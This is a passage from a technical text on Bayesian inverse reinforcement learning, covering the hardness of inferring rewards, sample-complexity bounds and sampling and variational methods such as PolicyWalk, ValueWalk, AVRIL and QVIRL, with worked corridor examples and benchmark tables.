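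Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2019) proved a stronger hardness result in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*. If we write the horizon in binary, computing an optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete, which means that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. This is partly because binary makes the input so short. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, and each extra digit doubles the number of steps in backward induction. The result rarely matters for inferring rewards, because a complete demonstration lists H states and H actions, so the input is already longer than H. It could matter if the robot saw only a few steps of a very long task.

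The number of states is a more common obstacle. If a room contains 20 objects and each is either in or out of place, there are over a million states, and S² is about 10¹². A designer can describe this task compactly, with one variable per object, but that does not make planning correspondingly easy. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies these problems by the type of policy and how the task is written down. They range from problems that suit parallel computers to problems that can require exponential space, and some are provably intractable. Planning is also harder if the person cannot see the whole state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that this version is PSPACE-complete. A related difficulty arises when the robot must act while still uncertain about the reward.

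### Searching through the candidates

Suppose a designer allows ten reward levels for each of nine cells, which gives 10⁹ reward functions. With deterministic moves, five actions and ten steps, planning takes 450 operations per reward function, so a robot that performs a billion operations per second can check them all in under eight minutes. With sixteen cells there are 10¹⁶ reward functions, and checking them would take about 250 years. The number of possibilities also grows exponentially when the robot has to infer which of k goals a person has. There are 2^k combinations, about a million for 20 goals and a trillion for 40.

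A long list of goals does not by itself make the search hard. If each goal affected different actions, the robot could infer the goals one at a time, and 40 goals would need only 80 checks. But when many goals jointly influence the actions, finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, as Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010) prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. The models that Baker and colleagues tested are tractable because each action depends on only a few unknowns.

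The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about goals. A 3SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Blokpoel and colleagues give an example with five variables and two clauses, "G1 or not G2 or not G3" and "G3 or G4 or not G5". The puzzle is to find values that satisfy every clause, or to show that none exist. The translation works like this:

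- Each variable becomes a goal that the person has or lacks, with equal prior probability.
- Each clause becomes an action. The person takes it with probability 1 if their goals satisfy the clause, and with probability 0 otherwise.
- The state records whether the person has taken every action so far.
- The robot observes that the person took them all.

A combination of goals now has positive posterior probability only if it satisfies every clause. In the example, 24 of the 32 combinations do. An algorithm that finds the most probable goals therefore also solves the puzzle, and we can check its answer against the clauses. The translation is quick, so a polynomial-time algorithm for inferring goals would give one for 3SAT.

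According to the published proof, a combination satisfying every clause has probability 1. That is true only if there is a single solution, and in the example each solution has probability 1/24. If the puzzle has no solution, the observations are impossible and the posterior is undefined. The conclusion still holds despite both problems, because we can check any combination the algorithm returns. We can also replace the zero probabilities with a small number such as 0.01, and the most probable goals will still satisfy every clause whenever that is possible.

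Computing exact posterior probabilities is no easier than finding the most probable goals. A robot that could compute them could solve the puzzle by fixing one goal at a time, each time choosing a value with positive probability and then recomputing the probabilities for the remaining goals.

Blokpoel and colleagues show that inference from short demonstrations can be just as hard, because a single action can depend on all the clauses at once. A table of that action's probabilities would have 2^k rows, so this version of the proof represents them with a formula instead. Longer demonstrations do not necessarily make the inference easier, since the extra actions may reveal nothing about the goals.

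The problem is tractable when there are few goals, because the robot can check every combination. Blokpoel and colleagues add that it is tractable when one explanation is very probable. A search can fix the goals one at a time and discard any partial combination whose probability falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, at most two partial combinations survive at each stage. However, this probability must be the joint probability of the goals and the observations, not the posterior probability of the goals. If a 3SAT puzzle has exactly one solution, that solution has a posterior probability of 1, but complexity theorists believe that finding it is about as hard as solving any other 3SAT puzzle.

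The proof also relies on freely chosen action probabilities. A Boltzmann-rational person's probabilities come from rewards and transitions, so the proof does not show that inference is hard for that model. A small construction shows that it is hard when each goal is either on or off. Suppose the task has one step and many starting states. In each state, going left earns a reward of 1 for every goal the person has from a particular group of three, and going right always earns a reward of 1. The robot sees the person go left once and right once from each state, and β = 1. This pair of choices has probability 0.25 if the person has exactly one of the three goals, 0.20 if they have none or two, and 0.10 if they have all three. The most probable combination of goals therefore has exactly one from every group, if any combination does. Deciding whether such a combination exists is another NP-hard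 problem, called one-in-three satisfiability.

This search is hard because each goal must be on or off. If the person could care about each goal to any degree, the same likelihood would have no separate peaks, and the robot could find the best explanation by making small changes that each increase the likelihood.

### When the posterior has a single peak

The same is true of some longer tasks. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, and φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ. For an entropy-regularised person in a deterministic task, the maximum-entropy formula gives

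log p(τ | w) = β w·φ(τ) − log Σ exp(β w·φ(τ′))

The sum is over all action sequences τ′ from the same start. The first term is linear in w and the log-sum-exp is convex, so subtracting the log-sum-exp makes the log-likelihood concave. Its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points, so it cannot have two separate peaks.

In the corridor, let a be the reward for entering A and d the reward for entering D, with nothing for B or C. The person goes right twice and then stays at D. If we group the 27 possible action sequences by how often they enter each end, then with β = 1 the log-likelihood is

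2d − log(8 + 5e^a + 5e^(2a) + 4e^(3a) + 3e^d + 2e^(2d))

With independent N(0, 1) priors on a and d, the posterior has one peak, at a = −0.34 and d = 1.01, and an uphill search finds it from any starting point. Listing every action sequence is impractical in a long task, since four actions and 20 steps give about 10¹² sequences. Soft backward induction computes the same sum over sequences in about H × S × A operations.

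A Gaussian prior adds another concave term, so the logarithm of the posterior is concave too. Known algorithms can sample from such a posterior in a time polynomial in the number of features. Ramachandran and Amir use a lemma that also covers posteriors that are nearly of this kind. For a random walk on a grid over n rewards, each between −R and R, the number of steps is of order

n² R² α² e^(2κ)

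times a logarithmic factor. Here α limits how steeply the log posterior changes, and κ is the furthest that it dips below what concavity would require. If it is concave, κ is zero. A dip of 5 multiplies the bound by about 22,000.

Boltzmann choice on optimal Q-values does not guarantee a concave log-likelihood. An optimal Q-value is the highest total over all possible plans, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. The log-likelihood adds the Q-value of each action the person took, so it contains convex terms with a plus sign. The entropy-regularised model has such terms as well, but each one cancels against the soft value subtracted at the next step. With optimal Q-values, a maximum meets a log-sum-exp and the cancellation is incomplete. For a full demonstration in a deterministic task, what remains is

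β × total reward − log Σ exp(β Q_1(s_1, a)) + Σ log(probability of the best action at s_t)

The first two terms together are concave. The last sum, over steps 2 to H, may not be, because the chance of picking a best action falls when several actions are nearly tied and rises on either side of the near-tie.

For example, suppose only A has a reward and the person stays at B for all three steps, with β = 1. If the log-likelihood were concave, the probability in the middle column would be at least the geometric mean of the probabilities on either side.

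| Probability of staying at B three times | A worth −0.5 | A worth 0 | A worth 0.5 | Geometric mean of the outer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularised | 0.0533 | 0.0370 | 0.0190 | 0.0318 |
| Boltzmann | 0.0565 | 0.0370 | 0.0259 | 0.0382 |

The violation is slight and bounded. Each of the H − 1 leftover terms lies between −log A and zero, where A is the number of actions, so a single demonstration has κ of at most (H − 1) log A. In the corridor, this multiplies the bound on the number of steps by at most 81. But the limits on κ add up over demonstrations, so with ten demonstrations the factor can reach 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹. A sampler may still work well, because real dips are usually much smaller than these limits, but the lemma no longer guarantees it.

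The entropy-regularised model can also have more than one peak. If the robot sees only the start of a demonstration, no later term cancels the soft value of the last state it saw, so a convex term remains. Random transitions cause the same problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps and two states, x and y. The person starts in x. One action leads to y for certain, and the other leads to x or y with equal probability. On the second step, one action gives an unknown reward that depends on the state, and the other gives no reward. The person chooses the random action, lands in y and then takes the action with the unknown reward.

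| Reward in x, reward in y | Probability of these two actions |
|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.275 |
| −1, 3 | 0.193 |
| −4, 2 | 0.228 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two but explains the behaviour worse than either. Taking the gamble makes most sense if x is nearly as good as y, and their values differ most in the middle row.

Concavity can be restored by changing either the model or the score. The maximum-entropy distribution over whole trajectories keeps the log-likelihood concave even with random transitions, but treats the person as if they had some influence over how those transitions turn out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse a different score, which is always concave and compares the reward the person collected with the best achievable entropy-regularised total. It matches the log-likelihood in deterministic tasks, and in random ones it matches on average over unlimited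 data. With a finite number of demonstrations in a random task, this score is not the logarithm of a probability of the data, so combining it with a prior gives only an approximate posterior.

### How much data the robot needs

Metelli and colleagues study how many samples it takes to recover the feasible reward set of a person who never errs. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change at every step. The robot succeeds if every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in its estimated set, at every state, action and step, and the other way round. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on every task, any method needs a number of samples of order

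(H³ S A / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Each sample is a call to a simulator, not a demonstration. The robot picks any state, action and step and sees one random next state. It knows the person's policy but not the transition probabilities. There are H × S × A sets of transition probabilities to learn, and an error in one can affect the rewards of up to H later steps, which accounts for the remaining factor of H²/ε². If the transitions are the same at every step, the robot can pool its samples across steps, and H³ becomes H². With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the exact bounds are about 7 million samples in the general case and 700,000 if the transitions do not change. Sampling every combination of state, action and step equally often matches these rates up to logarithmic factors.

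Most of this cost disappears if the robot already knows how the environment works, as it does in the corridor. Metelli and colleagues also prove a bound for known transitions and an unknown policy:

S H log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

Here π_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the person takes any action. If it is 0.1, the same example needs about 11,000 observations of the person. The accuracy ε does not appear in the bound because the feasible set depends only on which actions the person ever takes. As π_min approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, since the robot can never be sure it has seen every action the person takes.

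These observations still assume that the robot can ask what the person would do in any state at any step, but demonstrations show only the states the person visits. Lazzati and Metelli show that the chance that N demonstrations miss at least one of these states is at most the number of these states times (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a demonstration passes through the least visited one. With 20 states and p = 0.05, about 120 demonstrations are enough to see them all with 95% probability.

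*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* gives bounds for recorded trajectories when the transitions are unknown. It measures error by how much the values of the states the person reaches differ between two rewards, so the robot does not have to be accurate about states that nobody visits. If all the data come from the expert, on the order of H³S²/ε² demonstrations are enough, up to logarithmic factors. If the robot can explore and ask the expert along the way, on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² is enough for accuracy under every policy. The corresponding lower bound is H³SA × min(S, A)/ε². By design, the method underestimates rewards where data are scarce, so that the robot does not plan a route through states it knows little about. The paper concludes that inferring rewards is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning in this sense.

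All these bounds grow with the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It proposes testing one reward at a time, by measuring how far the expert's total falls short of the best possible total under that reward. In the corridor, going right twice and staying at D falls short by 3 under θ1 and by nothing under θ2 or θ3. For linear tasks with d features, the proposed method needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples to learn the transitions, regardless of the number of states S. A Bayesian robot also scores candidates one at a time, so it never needs the whole feasible set.

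In Bayesian inference, we can also ask how much the next observation will teach the robot. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, as long as every policy still has more than a probability δ of losing at least ε, there is a state where seeing the expert act gives an expected information gain of at least

δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4 A² (A − 1)³ S)

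The theorem covers only discounted problems. It shows that learning cannot stall completely, but the guaranteed gain is tiny, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ with 100 states, 4 actions, β = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ε = 1.

Far fewer demonstrations can be enough when the person is entropy-regularised, the transitions are known and the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations. Earlier results gave only a 1/√n rate for the error in reproducing the person's behaviour. In deterministic tasks where the model of the person is correct, the squared error is of order d/n, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The error here gives most weight to the combinations of features that affect behaviour most. With random transitions the error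 can be larger, and it is not known whether any method can be both fast to compute and as accurate as the data allow. Belomestny and colleagues also prove finite-sample bounds for entropy-regularised behaviour, but they treat the data as a Markov chain with a stable long-run distribution, which suits one long recording better than many short tasks.

Suppose the person in the corridor is entropy-regularised with β = 1 and reward θ3, and the robot has to estimate a and d, whose true values are 1 and 2. The standard large-sample formula gives standard errors of 1.41/√n for a and 1.99/√n for d after n demonstrations, so reducing both to 0.1 or less takes about 400 complete demonstrations. If the robot only has to choose among the three candidates, each demonstration typically multiplies the odds of θ3 against θ2 by 1.37 and the odds of θ3 against θ1 by 3.2. Starting from equal priors, about 22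 demonstrations typically bring the odds of θ3 against each alternative to at least 1,000 to 1.

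## Computing the posterior

The best way to compute the posterior depends on how many rewards the robot considers and how long it takes to plan for each one. With three candidate rewards in the corridor example, the robot can compute the posterior exactly. If it has to learn what someone wants from the pixels of a video game, it must approximate at several points.

### Trying every candidate

When the designer can list the possible rewards, the robot works through the list:

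1. Run backward induction for a candidate to get its Q-values for every state, action and step.
2. Turn the Q-values into action probabilities, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the actions the person took.
3. Add the logarithm of the candidate's prior probability.
4. Once every candidate has a total, subtract the largest total from each, exponentiate, and divide by the sum.

Working with the logarithms of likelihoods prevents a common error in which every candidate reward function can end up with a likelihood of zero. For example, if a person chooses uniformly at random among three actions a thousand times, any particular sequence of choices has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

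The same steps work for a continuous range of rewards if the robot replaces the range with a grid. With 101 values for each unknown reward, two unknowns need 10,201 planning runs, which take less than a millisecond in the corridor. Each additional unknown multiplies the time by 101, so a grid is practical only for a few unknowns.

Enumeration has nothing to tune and no sampling error, so it is the best choice whenever the list is short enough. It is also useful in larger projects, because a designer can check a more complicated method against it on a tiny version of the task.

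### PolicyWalk

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the full list with a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir call their version PolicyWalk. It moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward vectors:

1. Start from a random reward vector and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector at random.
3. Compute the old policy's Q-values under the new reward. If no action beats the one the policy prescribes, the policy is still optimal. Otherwise, replan, using the old policy as a starting point.
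4. Divide the new reward's posterior probability by the current one's. Move if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current reward, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

The program doesn't need p(D), because it cancels in the ratio. But it has to compute the sum over actions in the Boltzmann likelihood at every move, because that sum changes with the reward.

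In the earlier example, the person goes right twice and stays at D, which gives a posterior of 0.014, 0.410 and 0.576 for θ1, θ2 and θ3. If the walk is at θ3 and the robot proposes θ2, the robot accepts the move with probability 0.410 / 0.576 = 0.71. It always accepts a proposed move from θ2 to θ3. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the walk spends 0.576 of its time at θ3 and 0.410 at θ2, so the proportions settle at the posterior. From θ2, the robot accepts a proposed move to θ1 only 3% of the time.

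Step 3 saves computation in the discounted tasks that Ramachandran and Amir study. For a fixed policy, each Q-value is a linear function of the rewards, so the robot can evaluate the old policy without a full search for a new one. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly saves computation by starting each round of planning from the values of the last accepted sample.

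These savings mostly disappear when the horizon is finite. Evaluating every action under the old policy takes one backward pass through the H steps, the same as backward induction. The robot could store the expected number of visits to each state after every action and use those to update the Q-values, but the table has up to H × S² × A entries and becomes out of date whenever the policy changes. In most finite-horizon tasks, rerunning backward induction at every move is simpler.

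Ramachandran and Amir prove that, under a uniform prior, PolicyWalk converges in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states N. The theorem requires rewards no larger than a constant divided by N. They argue that this is not a real restriction, since rescaling the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But rescaling changes the Boltzmann likelihood unless β grows to compensate, and then the bound no longer holds. Under the theorem's conditions, the whole set of demonstrations can change the odds between two reward functions by only a fixed factor, however large the task. The theorem therefore covers posteriors close to the prior, which are the easy ones to sample.

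Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had almost learned the optimal policy, and another planned a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean from PolicyWalk gave more accurate rewards and better policies than one of Ng and Russell's algorithms. They checked the posterior itself only on small tasks, such as one with 16 states, where the samples looked close to the set of rewards that had produced the same behaviour.

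PolicyWalk is easy to program and suits tasks with a few dozen unknown rewards where planning is fast. It also extends to unknowns other than the reward. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* puts a joint prior on the reward and the person's policy, and can add priors on the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

### Sampling with gradients

A random walk has to take small steps, because a large random jump usually lands on an improbable reward and the robot rejects it. Small steps make successive samples nearly identical, so the walk needs a great many of them.

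Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose reward vectors further from the current one. It treats the reward vector as the position of a puck sliding over a landscape in which probable rewards lie in the valleys. The robot gives the puck a random push, simulates its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. A common refinement, the no-U-turn sampler, stops the simulation when the path starts to double back.

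In a finite-horizon task, the derivative of an optimal Q-value with respect to a cell's reward is the expected number of times the person will enter that cell. Suppose the current reward is θ1 and the person goes left from B with three steps left. The best plans after left, stay and right enter A three times, twice and once. With β = 1, these actions have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the average is 2.575 visits. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's reward is the number of visits after going left minus this average, or 3 − 2.575 = 0.425. The slope is positive, so a larger reward at A would make this step more likely.

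The slope with respect to D's reward is zero, because none of these plans reach D. It stays zero until D is worth more than half as much as A, at which point someone who has gone right does better by continuing to D. In such flat regions, only the prior guides the sampler. The entropy-regularised model has no completely flat regions of this kind, because it gives some probability to every path.

### ValueWalk

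Bajgar and colleagues avoid planning altogether in their 2024 method, ValueWalk. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards takes only one application of the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of what follows. ValueWalk therefore samples Q-values and works out the reward that each set implies:

1. Propose a full set of optimal Q-values, using HMC.
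2. Compute the implied reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].
3. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations from the Q-values.
4. Compute the prior density of the implied reward and multiply it by a correction factor.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4, accept or reject the proposal, and record the implied reward.

The correction factor is there because the prior is defined over rewards, while the walk moves through Q-values. A small region of Q-values may correspond to a larger or smaller region of rewards. The ratio of their volumes is the determinant det(I − γP), where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under the policy that the Q-values imply. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant did not significantly change their samples.

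They timed three samplers on gridworlds, including PolicyWalk and a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC. The HMC version makes it possible to separate the benefit of using gradients from the benefit of sampling Q-values. The table gives the seconds each sampler took per effective sample, which is a sample worth as much as an independent draw.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
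| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

To draw a thousand effective samples on the largest grid, PolicyWalk would need almost three days, its gradient version about five hours, and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Using gradients makes this 13 times faster, and sampling Q-values makes it a further 24 times faster, but gradients hardly help when there are only nine states.

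The smallest grid, 3 by 3, also shows that a full posterior can capture relationships between rewards that a list of nine averages and error bars would lose. The agent starts in the top left corner. The top right corner is worth 10 and ends the task, and the cell between them is worth −30. From 50 demonstrated steps, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced posteriors with no significant differences in any cell. Most of the probability lay near the true rewards, except in the top right corner, where both positive and mildly negative rewards fitted the data. The agent might be going there to collect a reward or to escape penalties elsewhere. The samples distinguished these explanations, since the corner's reward was negative only when the other cells' rewards were negative too. In nearly all the samples, the top middle cell had a lower reward than the two cells below it.

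For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks, including the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander. ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than the AVRIL method, but took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. The neural-network version omits the correction factor because the number of weights doesn't match the number of rewards, so its samples come from an approximate posterior.

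### What a deadline changes

Bajgar and colleagues derive and test ValueWalk for discounted tasks. The finite-horizon version below is derived from the definitions and has not been tested experimentally.

Suppose first that the reward may differ at every step. The robot then samples Q_t(s, a) for all H × S × A combinations and computes

r_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − E[max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)]

with Q_{H+1} equal to zero. Each set of Q-values gives exactly one set of rewards, and backward induction recovers the Q-values from those rewards. For the correction factor, we need the matrix of derivatives of the rewards with respect to the Q-values. Changing Q_t changes r_t one for one, and it also changes r_{t−1}, but it has no effect on any other step's rewards. If we order the entries by step, the matrix is block-triangular with ones along the diagonal, so its determinant is 1. The correction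 factor disappears, and the prior density of the Q-values is simply the prior density of the implied rewards.

We can check the formula in the corridor. Under θ3, the Q-values for left, stay and right from B with three steps left are 3, 2 and 4, and the best totals afterwards are 2, 2 and 4. Subtracting gives the correct rewards of 1, 0 and 0. For an entropy-regularised person, the soft value replaces the maximum and the determinant is still 1. Shehab and colleagues' equations for that model have the same structure, with each step's reward depending only on the values at that step and the next.

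The method also works with a finite horizon, but it saves much less time. Computing the rewards takes about H × S² × A operations, and so does backward induction. In a discounted task, planning repeats a pass over all the states until the values converge. With γ = 0.9, reducing the initial error to 1% takes 44 passes. With a finite horizon, planning needs only one pass over the steps, so the 24-fold speedup in the table probably would not occur here. The robot can still compute the rewards for all steps at once on parallel hardware, whereas backward induction has to go step by step.

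A time-homogeneous reward causes a more serious problem. The corridor has 36 Q-values but only 12 rewards, one for each state-action pair, so the Q-values must satisfy 24 equations. Suppose the robot starts from the Q-values of θ3 and raises the value of going left from B on the first step from 3 to 3.5. The implied reward for that move becomes 1.5 on the first step but remains 1 on the other two. Almost any change to the Q-values breaks the equations, so a sampler that proposes Q-values freely has zero probability of satisfying them.

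The last-step Q-values are the rewards themselves, so if the robot sampled only those 12 values, it would still need backward induction to compute the earlier ones. Sampling only the 12 first-step Q-values might not be enough to determine the reward. For example, if a two-step task makes the person alternate between two places, both first-step Q-values equal the sum of the two places' rewards, so they don't determine either reward.

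A softer option is to let each step's reward differ from a shared reward by a small random amount, say with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over three steps, independent deviations of this size change a path's total reward by about 0.17, which matters little when the totals of different paths differ by 1. Smaller deviations confine the probable Q-values to a thinner region, so the sampler has to take smaller steps.

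When the reward is time-homogeneous and the task is small enough to plan exactly, it is usually better to sample rewards with HMC, running backward induction for each reward evaluated. With 144 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, one run of backward induction takes about 2 million operations. If each effective sample needs 100 runs, a thousand effective samples take about three and a half minutes at a billion operations per second. Computing the gradients adds a small multiple of that time.

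### Fitting a simpler distribution

Sampling becomes slow when there are thousands of unknowns. Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions q, such as normal distributions, and the program adjusts q to maximise

E_q[log p(D | r)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is larger when rewards drawn from q explain the demonstrations well. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q. If the family includes the exact posterior, that is the best choice. Otherwise, the program finds the member q with the smallest KL divergence from q to the posterior.

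The choice of family can make the approximate posterior badly overconfident. Suppose the corridor's four cells have independent N(0, 1) priors and the demonstrations measure the differences between cells to within about 0.1. The robot learns nothing about the average reward, so each cell's reward has a posterior standard deviation of 0.51, and the four rewards are strongly correlated. If the family contains only independent normal distributions, the closest one gives each cell a standard deviation of 0.11. Independent distributions can't represent this correlation, so the closest one has to be narrow enough to fit inside the region where the differences are right.

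In a task with a deadline and few states, the program can draw a reward from q, run backward induction, and differentiate through its H steps to improve q. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rejects this approach for complicated environments, where planning may take an unlimited number of updates. That objection does not apply to the smaller task because its number of steps is fixed.

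### AVRIL and its single set of Q-values

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), which was the first variational method for this problem. It trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a single Q-value for each action. The program maximises the sum of three terms:

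- how well the Q-values predict the person's actions
- minus the KL divergence between the reward distribution and the prior
- λ times the log density that the reward distribution gives to the implied reward, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′).

The third term links the two networks, and the designer chooses its weight λ. AVRIL needs no inner planning loop and no model of the environment, so it can learn from records alone. On intensive-care records, it predicted decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than five other imitation methods. Nobody knows the true reward in these data, so the test provides little evidence about the posterior.

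This step is weak because it uses one set of Q-values, which belongs to a single reward function, for a posterior over many. The paper calls the step "theoretically suspect". In a correct posterior, part of the uncertainty about a reward comes from uncertainty about the values of the current action and of what follows. AVRIL fixes those values, so the third term pulls the whole reward distribution towards a single number.

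We can calculate the strength of this pull for one observed transition. If the implied reward equals the prior mean, the best variance is (1 − λ) times the prior variance when λ is below 1, and zero when λ is 1 or more. This result doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so the width of the distribution mostly reflects λ, which the designer chose. An implied reward further from the prior mean changes the width, but the width still doesn't measure the evidence.

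Bajgar and colleagues observed this sensitivity on a 3-by-3 grid with five actions. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states, and with λ = 0.1 the result was almost the prior. The standard deviation collapses at values of λ well below 1, probably because several actions share one state's reward. If the third term is counted once for each of the five actions and the KL term only once, the variance reaches zero at λ = 0.2.

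AVRIL can represent a time-homogeneous reward with a deadline if the Q-network receives the number of steps left and the reward network does not. This is a soft version of the constraints in the previous derivation. However, each reward then appears in a consistency term for every step, so by the same calculation, collapse could occur in a 20-step task at λ = 0.05.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) extend AVRIL to learn from comparisons, ratings and emergency stops as well as demonstrations. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, and all of them are used to infer one distribution over rewards. The additional feedback is useful when demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined. They note that their definitions extend to finite horizons. The method still uses one Q-network and a weighted consistency term, so its uncertainty estimates need the same scrutiny as AVRIL's.

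### QVIRL

Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces the single Q-values with a joint normal distribution over them. It works as follows:

1. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean Q-value, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers that describes the pair.
2. A kernel compares these lists to give the correlation between any two Q-values.
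3. An approximate formula gives the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values.
4. The Bellman equation turns the distribution over Q-values into a distribution over rewards.
5. The program adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

The fourth step takes the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, which is not normally distributed. QVIRL approximates it with Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the maximum of two values at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. For example, the maximum of two independent N(0, 1) values has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A simpler version uses the Q-value distribution of the action with the highest mean, which here would give mean 0 and variance 1. Bajgar and colleagues recommend getting the simpler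 version to work first.

The third step averages each action's probability before taking the logarithm, whereas standard variational inference averages the logarithms. The objective is therefore only similar to the standard one, and experiments have to show whether the resulting distribution is close to the posterior.

When the task has a deadline and the reward may change at every step, QVIRL needs the number of steps left as an input, and it uses no discounting. On the last step, the reward equals the Q-value. If the reward function is the same at every step, there are again more Q-values than free rewards. Bajgar and colleagues describe the same difficulty for discounted tasks whose reward depends only on the state, where the joint distribution becomes singular (confined to a surface with no volume). They solve it by modelling one value per state, so that there are as many values as free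 rewards. In the corridor, the two can't be matched this simply, because each cell has a different value at each step.

### Testing the posteriors

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution and used that distribution as the methods' prior. The demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and provided five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so the data covered at most 25 of the 64 states. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as a reference for the true posterior.

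| Average over 100 grids | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| True action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

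AVRIL's 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even though Bajgar and colleagues had chosen λ on ten other grids to make AVRIL match ValueWalk as closely as possible. A robot that relied on those intervals would often assign high probability to wrong reward values.

QVIRL's 90.1% coverage is good, but the prior would also have covered the true reward about 90% of the time, since it matched the distribution that generated the rewards. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything. The distance from ValueWalk's rewards is more informative, and QVIRL does much better than AVRIL on that measure. Its advantage is smaller for action probabilities, where QVIRL differs from ValueWalk by 0.21 and AVRIL by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. QVIRL therefore estimates uncertainty about rewards well, but its predictions of behaviour still differ noticeably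 from those of the reference posterior. All three methods were given the demonstrator's exact model and β.

Bajgar and colleagues then used QVIRL on two Atari games, giving it 20 demonstrations and only screen images as input. They compared the policies it learned with those from behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of soft Q-values.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-likelihood of new expert actions (Pong, Space Invaders) |
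|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81, −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43, −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79, −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09, −5.19 |

QVIRL plays about as well as IQ-Learn and also provides a distribution over rewards. It is the first Bayesian method shown to learn from raw pixels. Both games have six basic actions, so if the reported log-likelihoods are averages per action, as their size suggests, guessing uniformly would score −1.79 and beat every method in the table. The comparison also favours QVIRL, because Bajgar and colleagues averaged over uncertain Q-values only for that method, which protects it from the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. These games have no reference posterior, so the results show that QVIRL scales, but not that its uncertainty is accurate.

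Designing the prior also took considerable work. For each game, they combined several measures of how similar two screens are, including ones based on local image patches and on movement between frames, and chose the weights by hand.

### Learning the likelihood from other tasks

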